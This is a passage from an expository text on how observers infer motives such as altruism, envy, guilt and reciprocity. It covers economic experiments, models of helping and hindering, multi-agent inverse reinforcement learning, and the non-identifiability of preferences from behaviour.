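| Selfish | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Under the softmax rule with η = 1, the first three agents each choose (3, 3) over (4, 1) with probability 0.55, and the selfish agent does so with probability 0.27. Giving up 1 so that the stranger gets 2 more is therefore some evidence against selfishness, but it doesn't help the observer distinguish altruism from guilt.

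A choice between (3, 3) and (3, 5) is more useful for telling these motives apart. The altruist takes (3, 5) with probability 0.77, the one who dislikes only being ahead is indifferent, and the one who dislikes any gap takes it with probability 0.31. If the observer thought these three equally likely and she takes (3, 5), he should put 0.49 on altruism, 0.32 on a dislike of being ahead and 0.20 on a dislike of any gap. The selfish chooser is indifferent too, so the observer needs the earlier choice as well.

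The ordinary dictator game never offers the second choice, because the total is fixed. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025, revised 2026) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that giving is then the same act as reducing the gap. Each unit the dictator gives lowers her payoff by 1, raises the stranger's by 1 and, until the two payoffs are equal, narrows the gap by 2. With s = 1, her utility changes by a + 2g − 1, so the observer can learn only about the sum a + 2g. A dictator with a = 0.8 and g = 0.2 will split the money equally, and so will one with a = 0 and g = 0.6.

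### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and John Miller varied what a gift cost. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another student in 8 or 11 problems. In one problem, a token was worth 1 point if the student kept it and 3 points to the other student if she gave it away. In another, the values were reversed. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one decision chosen at random.

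Because the price of giving varied, a student's choices could violate GARP or one of the related axioms of revealed preference. Only 18 students violated any of them, and 3 did so by more than a small margin. If the students had chosen at random, 78% of those with 8 problems and 95% of those with 11 would have committed a violation. Nearly all the students therefore gave as if they were maximising some utility function, so their giving was probably not just confusion.

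The students' utility functions varied. About 23% of the students kept everything, 14% always made the payoffs equal, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these types, the shares became 47%, 30% and 22%. A dislike of being ahead can't explain the students who gave tokens to whoever gained most, because they would turn 40 tokens into 120 points for a stranger and none for themselves. The equal splitters' motive is less clear, since they may dislike unequal payoffs or care most about whoever has least.

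The averages also provide some evidence about motives. When students had 60 tokens worth 1 point to either person, they passed on 14.6 on average. When each passed token was worth 2 points to the other student, they passed on 19.4. Students who wanted only equal payoffs would have passed on 30 in the first case and 20 in the second, so a desire for equality alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase suggests that at least some students cared how much the other student gained.

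Some students were also willing to pay to make someone else worse off. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of them fixed divisions of tokens and let them choose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If a student had 10 tokens and the other student had 130, choosing 6 cents instead of 10 would cost her 40 cents and the other student $5.20. Eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents at least once, usually when the other student had more tokens, but only one chose zero.

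### Ahead and behind

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, gave people choices between two fixed divisions, much like (3, 3) and (3, 5). Their 29 games had 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. These are some of the games in which only one person had a choice, with her own payoff first:

| Options | Share choosing the second |
|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | 69% |
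| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | 49% |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | 73% |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | 33% |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | 0% |

In the first game, 31% of choosers refused to let the other person have more, even though it would have cost them nothing, as someone who dislikes being behind would. But in the second, about half gave up 25 so that the other person could get 350 more and come out far ahead, which neither guilt nor envy can explain. In the third and fourth games, helping costs 100 and brings the other person 400. If people gave the other's payoff a constant weight, they would help equally often in both, but they helped much less often in the fourth, where helping would put them behind. The comparison isn't perfect, because the third game took place in Berkeley and the fourth in Barcelona.

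Charness and Rabin summarised the choices by giving a weight w to the other person's payoff and 1 − w to the chooser's own. Their best estimate of w was 0.42 when the chooser was ahead and about 0 when the chooser was behind.

These two weights look like evidence of guilt, but they fit a different motive equally well:

| | Guilt only | Altruism and envy |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (s) | 1 | 0.58 |
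| Other's payoff (a) | 0 | 0.42 |
| Envy (e) | 0 | 0.42 |
| Guilt (g) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Value of (4, 1) | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Value of (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Value of (3, 5) | 3 | 3 |

The first person doesn't care about the stranger's payoff for its own sake but dislikes having more than the stranger. The second cares about it a lot but envies anyone who has more than she does. They assign the same value to every pair of payoffs, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices between divisions of money. In general, adding the same amount to a and e and subtracting it from s and g leaves every utility unchanged. As with potential shaping, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The observer can learn the sum of envy and guilt, which determines how much more a person cares about the stranger when she is ahead, but not how much of the sum is envy and how much is guilt.

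### 625 games and 526 utility functions

Stanley and colleagues tried to separate the motives by using many more games and utility functions. Their 73 participants, all students, played online in groups of four to eight. They took turns choosing between two divisions of points and predicting what another player would choose. Each of the four payoffs in a game was a random whole number from 1 to 5, so there were 5⁴ = 625 possible games. Each student made about 120 choices and predictions, with eight seconds for each.

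The 526 candidate functions came from switching 17 features on or off, such as whether the function included altruism or treated envy and guilt separately. Stanley and colleagues compared them with a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The best-scoring function had separate weights for one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt, plus three exponents that let an amount's influence grow faster or slower than the amount itself. The forms used by Andreoni and Miller and by Charness and Rabin ranked 255th and 268th. The best-scoring function did not fit everyone best. When each student could be matched with either of two functions, 37 of the 73 fitted better with one that counted payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3 points.

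With the winning function, the average weights were:

| | In the students' own choices | In their first expectations of others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Stanley and colleagues conclude that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. They excluded students with negative weights and averaged the individual ratios of the remaining 30. A few people with altruism close to zero can raise such an average a lot. Among the same 30, the student's own payoff had on average 76% of the combined weight, or about three times the stranger's share. Neither figure includes guilt, which also led the students to give.

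A third of the students had a negative altruism weight, so they preferred the other player to get less. Stanley and colleagues suggest that malice towards strangers is more common than earlier studies found, but the evidence for this is weak. The students received course credit instead of money, so they lost only points by hurting someone. They also had just eight seconds per choice, so a weight near zero could easily come out negative by chance. Students could meet the same player again, so some may have been punishing or rewarding earlier choices.

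### Which is stronger, envy or guilt?

Guilt was stronger than envy in 68% of the students, but as observers, only 42% initially expected others to feel more guilt than envy. Their expectations had little to do with how much weight they themselves gave to guilt and envy, so they don't seem to have assumed that others were like themselves.

Their expectations were closer to earlier research. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. All of these came from a 1999 model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that has no separate term for altruism. Stanley and colleagues argue that leaving out altruism made envy look too strong relative to guilt. But in a linear model the omission should do the reverse, because a person's concern for the other player's payoff will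 show up as more guilt when she is ahead and less envy when she is behind. A more plausible explanation, which Stanley and colleagues also mention, is the narrow range of payoffs in many earlier studies.

*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) also finds support for envy, using a trust game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share or not. When the first player's initial allocation doubled, the frequency of sharing fell from 44% to 20%. Stringhi attributes this mainly to envy, the dislike of being behind. But guilt, the dislike of being ahead, could produce a similar drop, because someone who feels only guilt has little reason to share with a richer person.

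The estimates of envy and guilt are also less reliable than those of how much people care when ahead and when behind. Separate linear terms for envy and guilt don't make both measurable, as the two people with identical utilities show, although Stanley and colleagues say that separate terms do. In the winning function, only the exponents can separate them. The exponents averaged 1.34 for the other's payoff and 1.38 for gaps, so doubling a gap more than doubled its effect. But when Stanley and colleagues simulated students with known weights and tried to recover the values, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism, 0.60 for guilt and only 0.37 for the gap exponent.

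They also compared two agents without exponents, one with more guilt and one with more envy. The guilty agent fitted the choices better when they assumed a high weight on own payoff and little altruism, and the envious one fitted better when they assumed the opposite. The comparison can't show whether guilt or envy explains the choices, because every guilty agent makes exactly the same choices as some envious agent who puts less weight on her own payoff and more on the other person's. The students cared more about a stranger's payoff when they were ahead, as Charness and Rabin had found, but it remains uncertain whether guilt is the reason.

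### How people learn someone's motives

Stanley and colleagues also tested how observers revise their beliefs about an agent's motives. Another 83 participants watched four computer agents choose and predicted what each would do next. One agent wanted the largest total, one wanted the most for itself, one wanted to beat the other player, and one wanted to lose points. The first three would all take an option worth 4 more points to themselves and 2 more to the other player, so observers often learned little from a single choice. An agent that chose to lose 2 points when the other player would lose 4 could only be the competitive one or the one that wanted to lose points.

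The best model of the participants' predictions assumed they were Bayesian observers who assigned a probability to every combination of self-interest and altruism on a fine grid. It outperformed more than 15,000 models in which observers sort people into a few types, such as selfish and competitive. People apparently judge generosity by degree, at least in a simple task with repeated evidence. The comparison covered only the weights on self-interest and altruism, so it doesn't show whether observers can distinguish guilt from altruism.

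### The pleasure of giving and the wish to look good

Warm glow is even harder to separate from altruism because it depends on who makes the transfer. If a dictator gives $1, her choice reveals only the total of any pleasure she takes in the stranger's gain and any pleasure she takes in giving. To separate the two, an observer would have to know how much she values the stranger's gain when she has no say in it, but then she makes no choice that could reveal this. Similarly, no choice could reveal whether Köszegi and Rabin's person likes painful death best when she has no alternative.

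Some researchers have therefore looked at brain activity. Mukherjee (2013), in *Concerns with attempts by neuroeconomics to answer the philosophical question*, discusses a 2007 experiment by William Harbaugh and colleagues that compared compulsory and voluntary transfers to charity. Both activated brain areas associated with reward, and voluntary transfers activated them more, as one would expect if people felt both altruism and warm glow. However, Mukherjee objects that the same areas are active in other tasks, including moral decisions, and that one of them responds to expected losses as well as gains. Activity in these areas doesn't prove that giving was pleasant, let alone show why.

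Choices give partial evidence of a giver's motives. Suppose the dictator can either give 1 herself, so that the stranger gets 2, or let the experimenter take 1 from her and give the stranger 3. If she cares only about the payoffs and has an altruism weight above zero, she will usually choose the second option. If she chooses the first, she probably values the act of giving. Choosing the second doesn't rule out warm glow, because she may feel that she has given by agreeing to it.

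Reputation is easier to test as a motive, because an experiment can hide who gave what. In a double-blind experiment, even the experimenter can't tell. Andreoni and Miller cite two such studies from 1996, in which people gave away 9% and 15% on average, compared with 23% for their own students when each point given up provided the recipient with one point. These were separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed, but the wish to look generous probably explains part of the giving in ordinary dictator games.

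A dictator whom nobody can identify may still want to think well of herself. *Corrigendum* (Fehr, 2025), a correction to a survey of this research, describes Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele's theory that people who are only weakly altruistic may avoid finding out how their choices affect others, because not knowing lets them act selfishly and still see themselves as fairly generous. An observer could test for this motive by offering the dictator free information about what each option would do to the stranger. If she gives when she knows the consequences but declines the information when it is optional, she probably gives partly to protect her self-image.

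### Giving outside the laboratory

These results may not reveal much about altruism outside the experiments. Most participants were students deciding what to do with money or points that researchers had just given them. They knew they were being studied, and hiding their identity seems to reduce giving considerably. Few decisions in ordinary life involve a complete stranger who can never respond. Charness and Rabin urge caution in extrapolating from their results, and Stanley and colleagues note that their nine-to-one ratio does not show how people treat those they know.

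One reply is that the same preferences predict behaviour in different games. Andreoni and Miller applied the utility functions they had estimated to their earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which each player earns more by defecting, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The estimates implied that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate with randomly assigned partners, and about 20% did. The estimates also predicted average giving in several other dictator experiments quite well. But this shows only that results from one laboratory game apply to others, and Andreoni and Miller excluded the two double-blind studies because the procedure seemed to change the situation too much.

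Evidence from outside the laboratory is a better reply. In *Social Preferences*, the survey that contains the correction, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. They find that laboratory and field studies agree on several questions, including how unequal wages affect morale, why employees resist wage cuts and how people sort themselves into occupations. This agreement would be hard to explain if people cared about others only when an experimenter was watching.

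This is a good reason to think that concern for others exists outside the laboratory, but it doesn't justify using a dictator game result to predict what someone will do for a friend. An observer who learned that the student gives strangers a fifth of her money would still know little about how much her friend's exam matters to her. He would learn more from how many evenings she gives up for the friend, especially if she doesn't enjoy writing up the notes. But the friend can return the favour, so she may be helping in the hope of getting something back, a motive the dictator game was designed to remove.

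## Helping and harming over a course of interaction

In a dictator game, the observer can safely assume that the stranger wants money. But when two people act over time, the observer often has to infer what each wants before judging whether one is helping the other. Suppose Maria, a cook, puts a tomato on her colleague Ben's chopping board. This saves Ben a trip to the fridge if he is making tomato soup, but gets in his way if he is making a cake.

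Suppose Maria knows whether Ben wants the tomato, but the observer doesn't and gives it a probability of 0.5. If Maria wants to help, she puts the tomato there with probability 0.9 if Ben wants it and 0.1 if he doesn't. If she wants to hinder him, these probabilities are reversed. Her action alone is no evidence of her motive, because its average probability is 0.5 under both motives. But Ben's response is evidence, because he chops the tomato with probability 0.9 if he wants it and 0.1 if he doesn't, and otherwise pushes it aside. An observer who initially thought both motives equally likely should give helping a probability of 0.82 if Ben chops the tomato and 0.18 if he pushes it aside.

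### Rewards that include another's rewards

In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) model this inference with one agent's reward inside another's. Their displays show a large and a small shape moving through a maze. The small one wants to reach a flower or a tree. The large one may want one of these too, or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward is:

reward = ρ × expected reward of the small agent − cost of own action

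An agent with a positive ρ is a helper, and one with a negative ρ is a hinderer. Moving reduces the agent's reward by 1, and staying put reduces it by 0.1. If a push raises the small agent's expected reward by 1, a helper that chooses without error and looks only one step ahead will push if ρ is at least 0.9. The size of the sacrifice therefore sets a lower bound on how much the helper cares, as it did for Sally's cookie.

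The model applies inverse planning to the large agent's actions, considering each goal the small agent might have. The large agent may help by pushing the small one, moving a boulder out of its path or stepping aside, but none of these movements counts as helping in itself.

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults 24 such scenes, stopping each at four points to ask what the large agent wanted. In one scene, the large agent passed over both the flower and the tree, so it might have wanted either. Then it stepped back to block the small agent's path, and people quickly concluded that it was hindering. The researchers compared their model with one that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how far each had just moved. These are the correlations with people's judgements:

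| Judgement | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The cues were good enough for identifying simple goals and whether the large agent had a social goal, but much worse for identifying which social goal it had. The cue model had an advantage because it was a regression on the participants' own answers, but it did not transfer well. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. The inverse planning model also had some advantage, because they had chosen the range of ρ and other settings to suit the displays.

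In one scene, the large agent gave the small one a single push towards a flower it had almost reached. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because the small agent would have got there anyway and the push required effort from the large agent. The model also can't explain why people help with a goal that they expect to fail. In both cases, people seem to count support for someone's efforts as help even when it makes little difference to the result.

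### What young children understand

If helping means raising another agent's utility, a good helper should save the other agent as much effort as possible. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, tested whether 12-month-olds expect this. The babies watched a helper repeatedly clear an obstacle from another agent's shortest path. They then looked for about as long when the helper moved an obstacle that wasn't in the way (15.9 seconds) as when it cleared the path again (16.4 seconds). But they looked longer when the other agent took an unnecessary detour (17.3 seconds) than when it took a direct path (10.0 seconds), so they did expect that agent to save its own effort.

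Three-year-olds did somewhat better. Shown two agents moving rocks, they identified the helper in 61% of trials when the other agent's action was irrelevant and in 64% when it was a hindrance. But when the children could clear either a short path or a long one, they chose the short one in only 59% of trials with one goal and 45% with two, which is consistent with guessing. An observer who assumed that these children helped efficiently could mistake a poor choice of rock for a lack of concern.

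Some sensitivity to need may come earlier. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed 16-month-olds two agents, each with a helper, trying to push boulders up hills, one steeper than the other. Fifteen of 20 toddlers reached for the helper at the steeper hill. In another experiment the hills were the same but one agent was weaker, and toddlers preferred the weaker agent's helper. Woo and colleagues note that some studies failed to replicate infants' preference for helpers, although a meta-analysis found a preference overall.

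### A different weight for each person

Maria may care more about her brother than about Ben. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, therefore give each other person a separate weight:

utility = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × sum over others j of αⱼ × welfare of j

Here c is how much the agent cares about others in general and αⱼ is the weight on person j. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build αⱼ mainly from a few relationships, such as being family, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours or simply being a person. If Maria gives kinship a weight of 0.3 and people in general 0.1, her brother gets 0.4 and a stranger 0.1. An observer who has seen her help her brother can then predict how she will treat a cousin she has never met, whereas with independent weights the observer would have to start again with each new person.

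The observer also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so each person's choices provide some evidence about the others. In a simulated society of 20 agents, a learner watched up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own family and group. It quickly estimated their weights, but its estimates for outsiders remained uncertain. The agents followed the model's own rules, so the simulation shows that such weights can be learned but not that people have them.

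### Why one partner is not enough

Suppose Maria passes Ben a tomato 73% of the time. She may want to help him, or she may just like passing things. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how an observer can tell. In their model, an agent in a group has this reward:

total reward = own reward + λ × average of the other agents' own rewards

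If everyone has an altruism weight λ of −1, the total rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. In a group of n agents who all have a weight of n − 1, everyone wants the same thing.

Suppose a tomato is worth 2 to Ben and nothing to Leo, another cook. By the softmax rule with η = 1, passing Ben a tomato must have a value of 1 to Maria, so her own reward for passing plus 2λ is 1. Three of the many solutions are:

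| Maria's motive | Own reward for passing | Altruism weight | Passes to Ben | Passes to Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes passing | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Wants to help | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loves passing, wishes her partners ill | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The three explanations remain equally good however long the observer watches her with Ben, but a few shifts with Leo will usually distinguish them. Her altruism weight is the difference between her log odds of passing to the two men, divided by the difference in what a tomato is worth to them. If she passes to Leo 27% of the time, her log odds with him are about −1, and her altruism weight is (1 − (−1))/(2 − 0) = 1.

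The new partner has to value a tomato differently enough from the old one. If a tomato were worth 1.8 to Leo, the helpful Maria would pass him one 69% of the time, and the observer would need hundreds of shifts to distinguish this from 73%. Changing partners also doesn't separate every kind of warm glow from altruism. If Maria enjoys being the person who makes someone else better off, that pleasure, like an altruistic motive, will be stronger with Ben than with Leo.

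The observer must also learn what tomatoes are worth to Ben and Leo. If a tomato were worth 4 to Ben, an altruism weight of 0.5 would explain Maria's behaviour just as well. But Ben would then take a tomato lying in front of him 98% of the time, compared with 88% if it were worth 2. This check works only if the cooks choose equally reliably, which Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for simplicity. If Ben's η were only 0.5 and a tomato were worth 4 to him, he would also take it 88% of the time, and the observer would overestimate Maria's altruism weight by a factor of two. The observer doesn't need to know η if it is the same for everyone, because it then scales all their rewards equally.

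### What changing partners can identify

Ben may take the tomato partly to please Maria, so the observer needs to see him with other partners too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general result for agents in a quantal response equilibrium, where each follows the softmax rule given how the others behave. It implies that an observer who sees only one group cannot distinguish the agents' own rewards from versions altered by potential shaping, even if the observer knows every altruism weight. A new partner acts differently, which changes the consequences of Maria's actions much as a new environment would.

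An observer who sees Maria in two groups that behave differently enough can infer her own reward up to a shift in each state. The exact condition on their behaviour concerns the transition probabilities that it creates for her. The shift has to be the same in every state if she is selfish, but if she cares about others, part of it could come from their rewards, so the observer has to determine those too. Once every agent has appeared in two suitable groups, the observer can infer the altruism weights exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant.

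Three groups can be enough. If three cooks work in pairs, all three possible pairs have to work together. For larger groups of n agents, n + 1 agents are enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice.

The proof supposes that the observer has Maria's altruism weight wrong and tries to make the error fit by changing something else:

- Changing the values she gives to future states doesn't work, because with two suitable groups these can shift only by a constant, and the error has different effects in different states.
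- Changing her own rewards could hide the error with Ben, but the same change would be wrong with Leo.
- Changing her partners' rewards could also hide it, but then the partners' own behaviour would no longer fit.

This argument assumes that her partners' rewards vary. If nothing in the kitchen mattered to any of them, she would act the same whatever her altruism weight was. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Villin and Dimitrakakis note that its condition is hard to check in practice.

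### Two Bayesian methods

Their first method extends Bayesian IRL to groups. For each candidate set of the agents' own rewards and altruism weights, it computes the equilibrium in every group and then the probability of the observed actions under that equilibrium. This is slow, because finding an equilibrium means solving all the agents' planning problems together. The method also assumes that each set of rewards has a single equilibrium, but some games have several. For example, two cooks trying not to collide in a narrow kitchen can settle on both keeping left or both keeping right.

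The second method first estimates which policies each group probably followed, then looks for rewards under which those policies would be nearly stable. The probability of a set of rewards falls exponentially with a gap that measures how far the policies are from equilibrium. One version of the gap is how much an agent could gain by switching to its best response to the others. Another is how far its policy is from a softmax response to them. The method tolerates departures from equilibrium, but the gap that worked best still compares policies with the softmax rule, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present the method as free of a behavioural model.

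They tested both methods on randomly generated games with 512 states. Three agents played at a time from a pool of four, which allowed four different groups. The agents' altruism weights ranged from −5 to 5. Every method got 200 sequences of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split evenly among the four. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism weights, where 1 is what random guessing would produce:

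| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, softmax gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Behaviour first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Rewards first | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Observing several groups cut the best method's altruism error by a factor of about 15 and its error in the agents' own rewards by a factor of about 7. Two older methods, which could use only one group, had altruism errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

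The method that starts with rewards did well even with one group, which seems to conflict with the idea that motives can't be separated using a single group. This is probably because the theorem allows any rewards, while in these games every player's own reward was 0 or 1 and the methods were given the range. That ruled out many of the alternatives that would otherwise fit the behaviour. In games with four players, this method was less reliable and got worse with more data. It was also about 16 times slower than the best method.

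Prior assumptions matter for both methods. In an earlier version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) report that when they made the prior over rewards nearly flat, estimates of the agents' own rewards became no better than guesses. Inference was also hard when agents acted almost at random or almost without error. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to these settings than estimates of the agents' own rewards were.

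### The kitchen test

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, and could block each other's access to the pot. After inferring the chefs' rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner. They gave this partner the inferred rewards of the chef it worked with and an altruism weight they chose, from −8 to 8.

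With data from all three pairs, the AI partner affected the remaining chef's results almost exactly as a partner who knew the true rewards would have. It could be helpful even though the method's data included no helpful behaviour. The error in the chef's results was 0.025, compared with 0.450 for MAMQL, one of the two older methods. When the researchers raised the MAMQL partner's altruism weight, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse.

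The likely reason is that this partner was trying to give the chef things he didn't want. MAMQL's error for the chefs' own rewards was 0.330, compared with 0.016 for the new method, but much of the difference came from the data. When the new method saw only one pair, its error in the chef's results was 0.330, much closer to MAMQL's 0.450. The chefs were also simulated agents that fitted the model's assumptions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

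### When the helper misjudges what others want

Maria can act on Ben's tastes only if she knows them. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know each other's own rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with one another. Suppose instead that Maria believes a tomato is worth 2 to Ben, when he actually hates tomatoes and one is worth −2 to him. Passing it is a slight effort for her, worth −1, and her altruism weight is 1, so she passes it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes she knows Ben's tastes will infer an altruism weight of −1, mistaking her kindness for hostility.

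People consider what someone knows when judging how much she cares about others. In *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023) asked adults to judge someone who took two treats from a box and left the rest for another person. When she preferred brownies, took two and left two cupcakes, participants thought she cared little about the other person if she didn't know his tastes, but that she cared about him if she knew he preferred cupcakes. Leaving one of each seemed considerate if she didn't know his tastes, but inconsiderate if she knew he preferred cupcakes.

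Davis and colleagues model this by replacing the other person's reward with the reward the chooser expects him to get. In two experiments with 40 participants each, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.89 and 0.87. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.58 for a model based only on how much the chooser gave up, and 0.01 for one based only on how much the other person gained. When participants knew how much the chooser cared about the other person, they could also use her choice to infer what she believed about his tastes.

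A helper who doesn't know someone's tastes may use her own as a guide. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents to estimate another agent's reward as what they would have earned in its place. In two of three games, the best of these agents cooperated as well as agents who could see the true rewards. But in the main experiments all the agents had the same reward function. Mohamed and colleagues note that when tastes differ, the estimate reflects only what the helper would have felt. If Maria loves tomatoes and reasons this way, she will keep giving them to Ben, even if he hates them. If the observer tells her that he does and she stops, she was probably trying to help.

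### When the helper has favourites

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent has the same altruism weight towards every partner. Suppose passing is worth −1 to Maria, and her altruism weight is 1 towards her friend Ben and 0 towards Leo. A tomato is worth 2 to Ben and, this time, 1 to Leo, so her log odds of passing are 1 with Ben and −1 with Leo. An observer who assumes a single weight will infer that it is 2 and that passing is worth −3 to her. Both numbers are wrong, but they fit her behaviour with both men perfectly.

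A third partner might expose the error, because a single weight would then have to fit three frequencies. But if the observer allows a separate weight for each partner, every new partner adds an unknown, so it is better to keep the same partner and change what he needs. When Ben is baking and has no use for tomatoes, Maria's log odds of passing him a tomato reveal her own reward for passing. The observer can then work out her weight for Ben from an ordinary day, and her weight for Leo from his shifts. Relationships, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use them, could also limit the unknowns if the observer knows who is related to whom. Even separate weights don't account for envy and guilt.

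### Kindness that expects a return

Maria may also help Ben because he will help her later. Suppose she is selfish, passing is worth −1 to her, and helping Ben makes him 50 percentage points more likely to do her a favour worth 5 on the next shift. With a discount factor of 0.8, this adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2 to the value of passing, bringing it to 1. She therefore passes Ben a tomato 73% of the time, as she would if she had an altruism weight of 1 and expected no favour in return.

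An observer can expose this motive by changing the prospect of a returned favour, but not by switching to a partner with different tastes. Leo has no use for tomatoes, so he won't return the favour if Maria gives him one, and she passes him a tomato 27% of the time whether she is strategic or altruistic. On Ben's last shift before he moves abroad, an altruistic Maria still passes him a tomato 73% of the time, but a strategic Maria does so 27% of the time. If she passes him one that day, the odds that she is an altruist rise by a factor of 2.7.

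A Markov decision process extended to several agents can represent strategic kindness only if its states record who has done whom a favour. Otherwise Ben's later help will seem unconnected to Maria's, and her investment will look like altruism. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that agents don't plan for the later repercussions of their actions. In their model, someone who exchanges favours with Ben simply gives his welfare more weight. An observer using this model would expect Maria to be just as kind on his last shift.

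The same problem arises with harm. Maria might hide the tomatoes for a day to make Ben start washing up. An observer who ignored the future would infer that Maria has a negative altruism weight, although she might not wish Ben any harm. If she hid them on his last shift too, spite would be a better explanation.

Even on the last shift, Maria may be thinking of her reputation with the other cooks. Davis and colleagues point out that someone who helps a friend move house may want to look helpful to their mutual friends. They suggest that less conspicuous kindness raises fewer doubts. A passenger who leaves a seat free for a pregnant traveller seems less concerned with her reputation than one who makes a show of offering it. Similarly, Maria might leave chopped tomatoes for the next shift without telling anyone. Such acts are good evidence of altruism because they are inconspicuous, but observers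 will often miss them for the same reason.

Many people probably help both out of altruism and because they expect something in return. Suppose Maria has an altruism weight of 0.5 and expects a return worth 1 to her. Passing has a value of −1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 1 on an ordinary shift and 0 on Ben's last shift. Her log odds of passing therefore drop by the value of the return she expected. The observer can measure this drop without knowing how much she dislikes passing or how much Ben likes tomatoes, as long as nothing else about the last shift changes how she feels about helping him.

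## When the observer's model of the agent is wrong

Maria must follow the softmax rule for the drop in her log odds on Ben's last shift to measure the return she expected. Every inference about an agent's goals relies on a behavioural model like this, which may be wrong. An observer wrongly assumed that the woman with the gym membership had a constant discount factor, and concluded that she got nothing from exercise. His model was misspecified, meaning it didn't contain the true one. He might try to avoid such errors by inferring how she chooses as well as her goals, but he can't determine both from her behaviour alone.

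### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose Maria always passes Ben a tomato when he is making soup and never when he is baking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skills and biases. At least four combinations fit Maria:

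| What Maria wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Ben to do well | She takes the best action for her goal |
| Ben to do badly | She takes the worst action for her goal |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that ignores rewards |

All four predict the same action in every situation, including those she has never faced. Watching her with Leo helped to separate altruism from a liking for passing things, but only because the observer assumed that her actions tended to serve her goals. Without that assumption, watching her with new partners or in new kitchens doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy if the observer can choose the planner freely, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards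 are.

Uncertainty about a person's goals matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about agents that don't know which reward function they should serve. Whatever such an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that contains Maria's true goals and planner can also compute her policy, by running the planner on the goals. A few more lines turn that policy into the third explanation (a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else) or the fourth (ignore the rewards and follow the policy). These two are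 therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. The second explanation differs from the first only by two changes of sign.

Even if one explanation is "not much longer" than another, the difference can still matter. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1. But we have no reason to expect the difference to favour Maria's true goal, since "take the worst action" is no longer than "take the best action".

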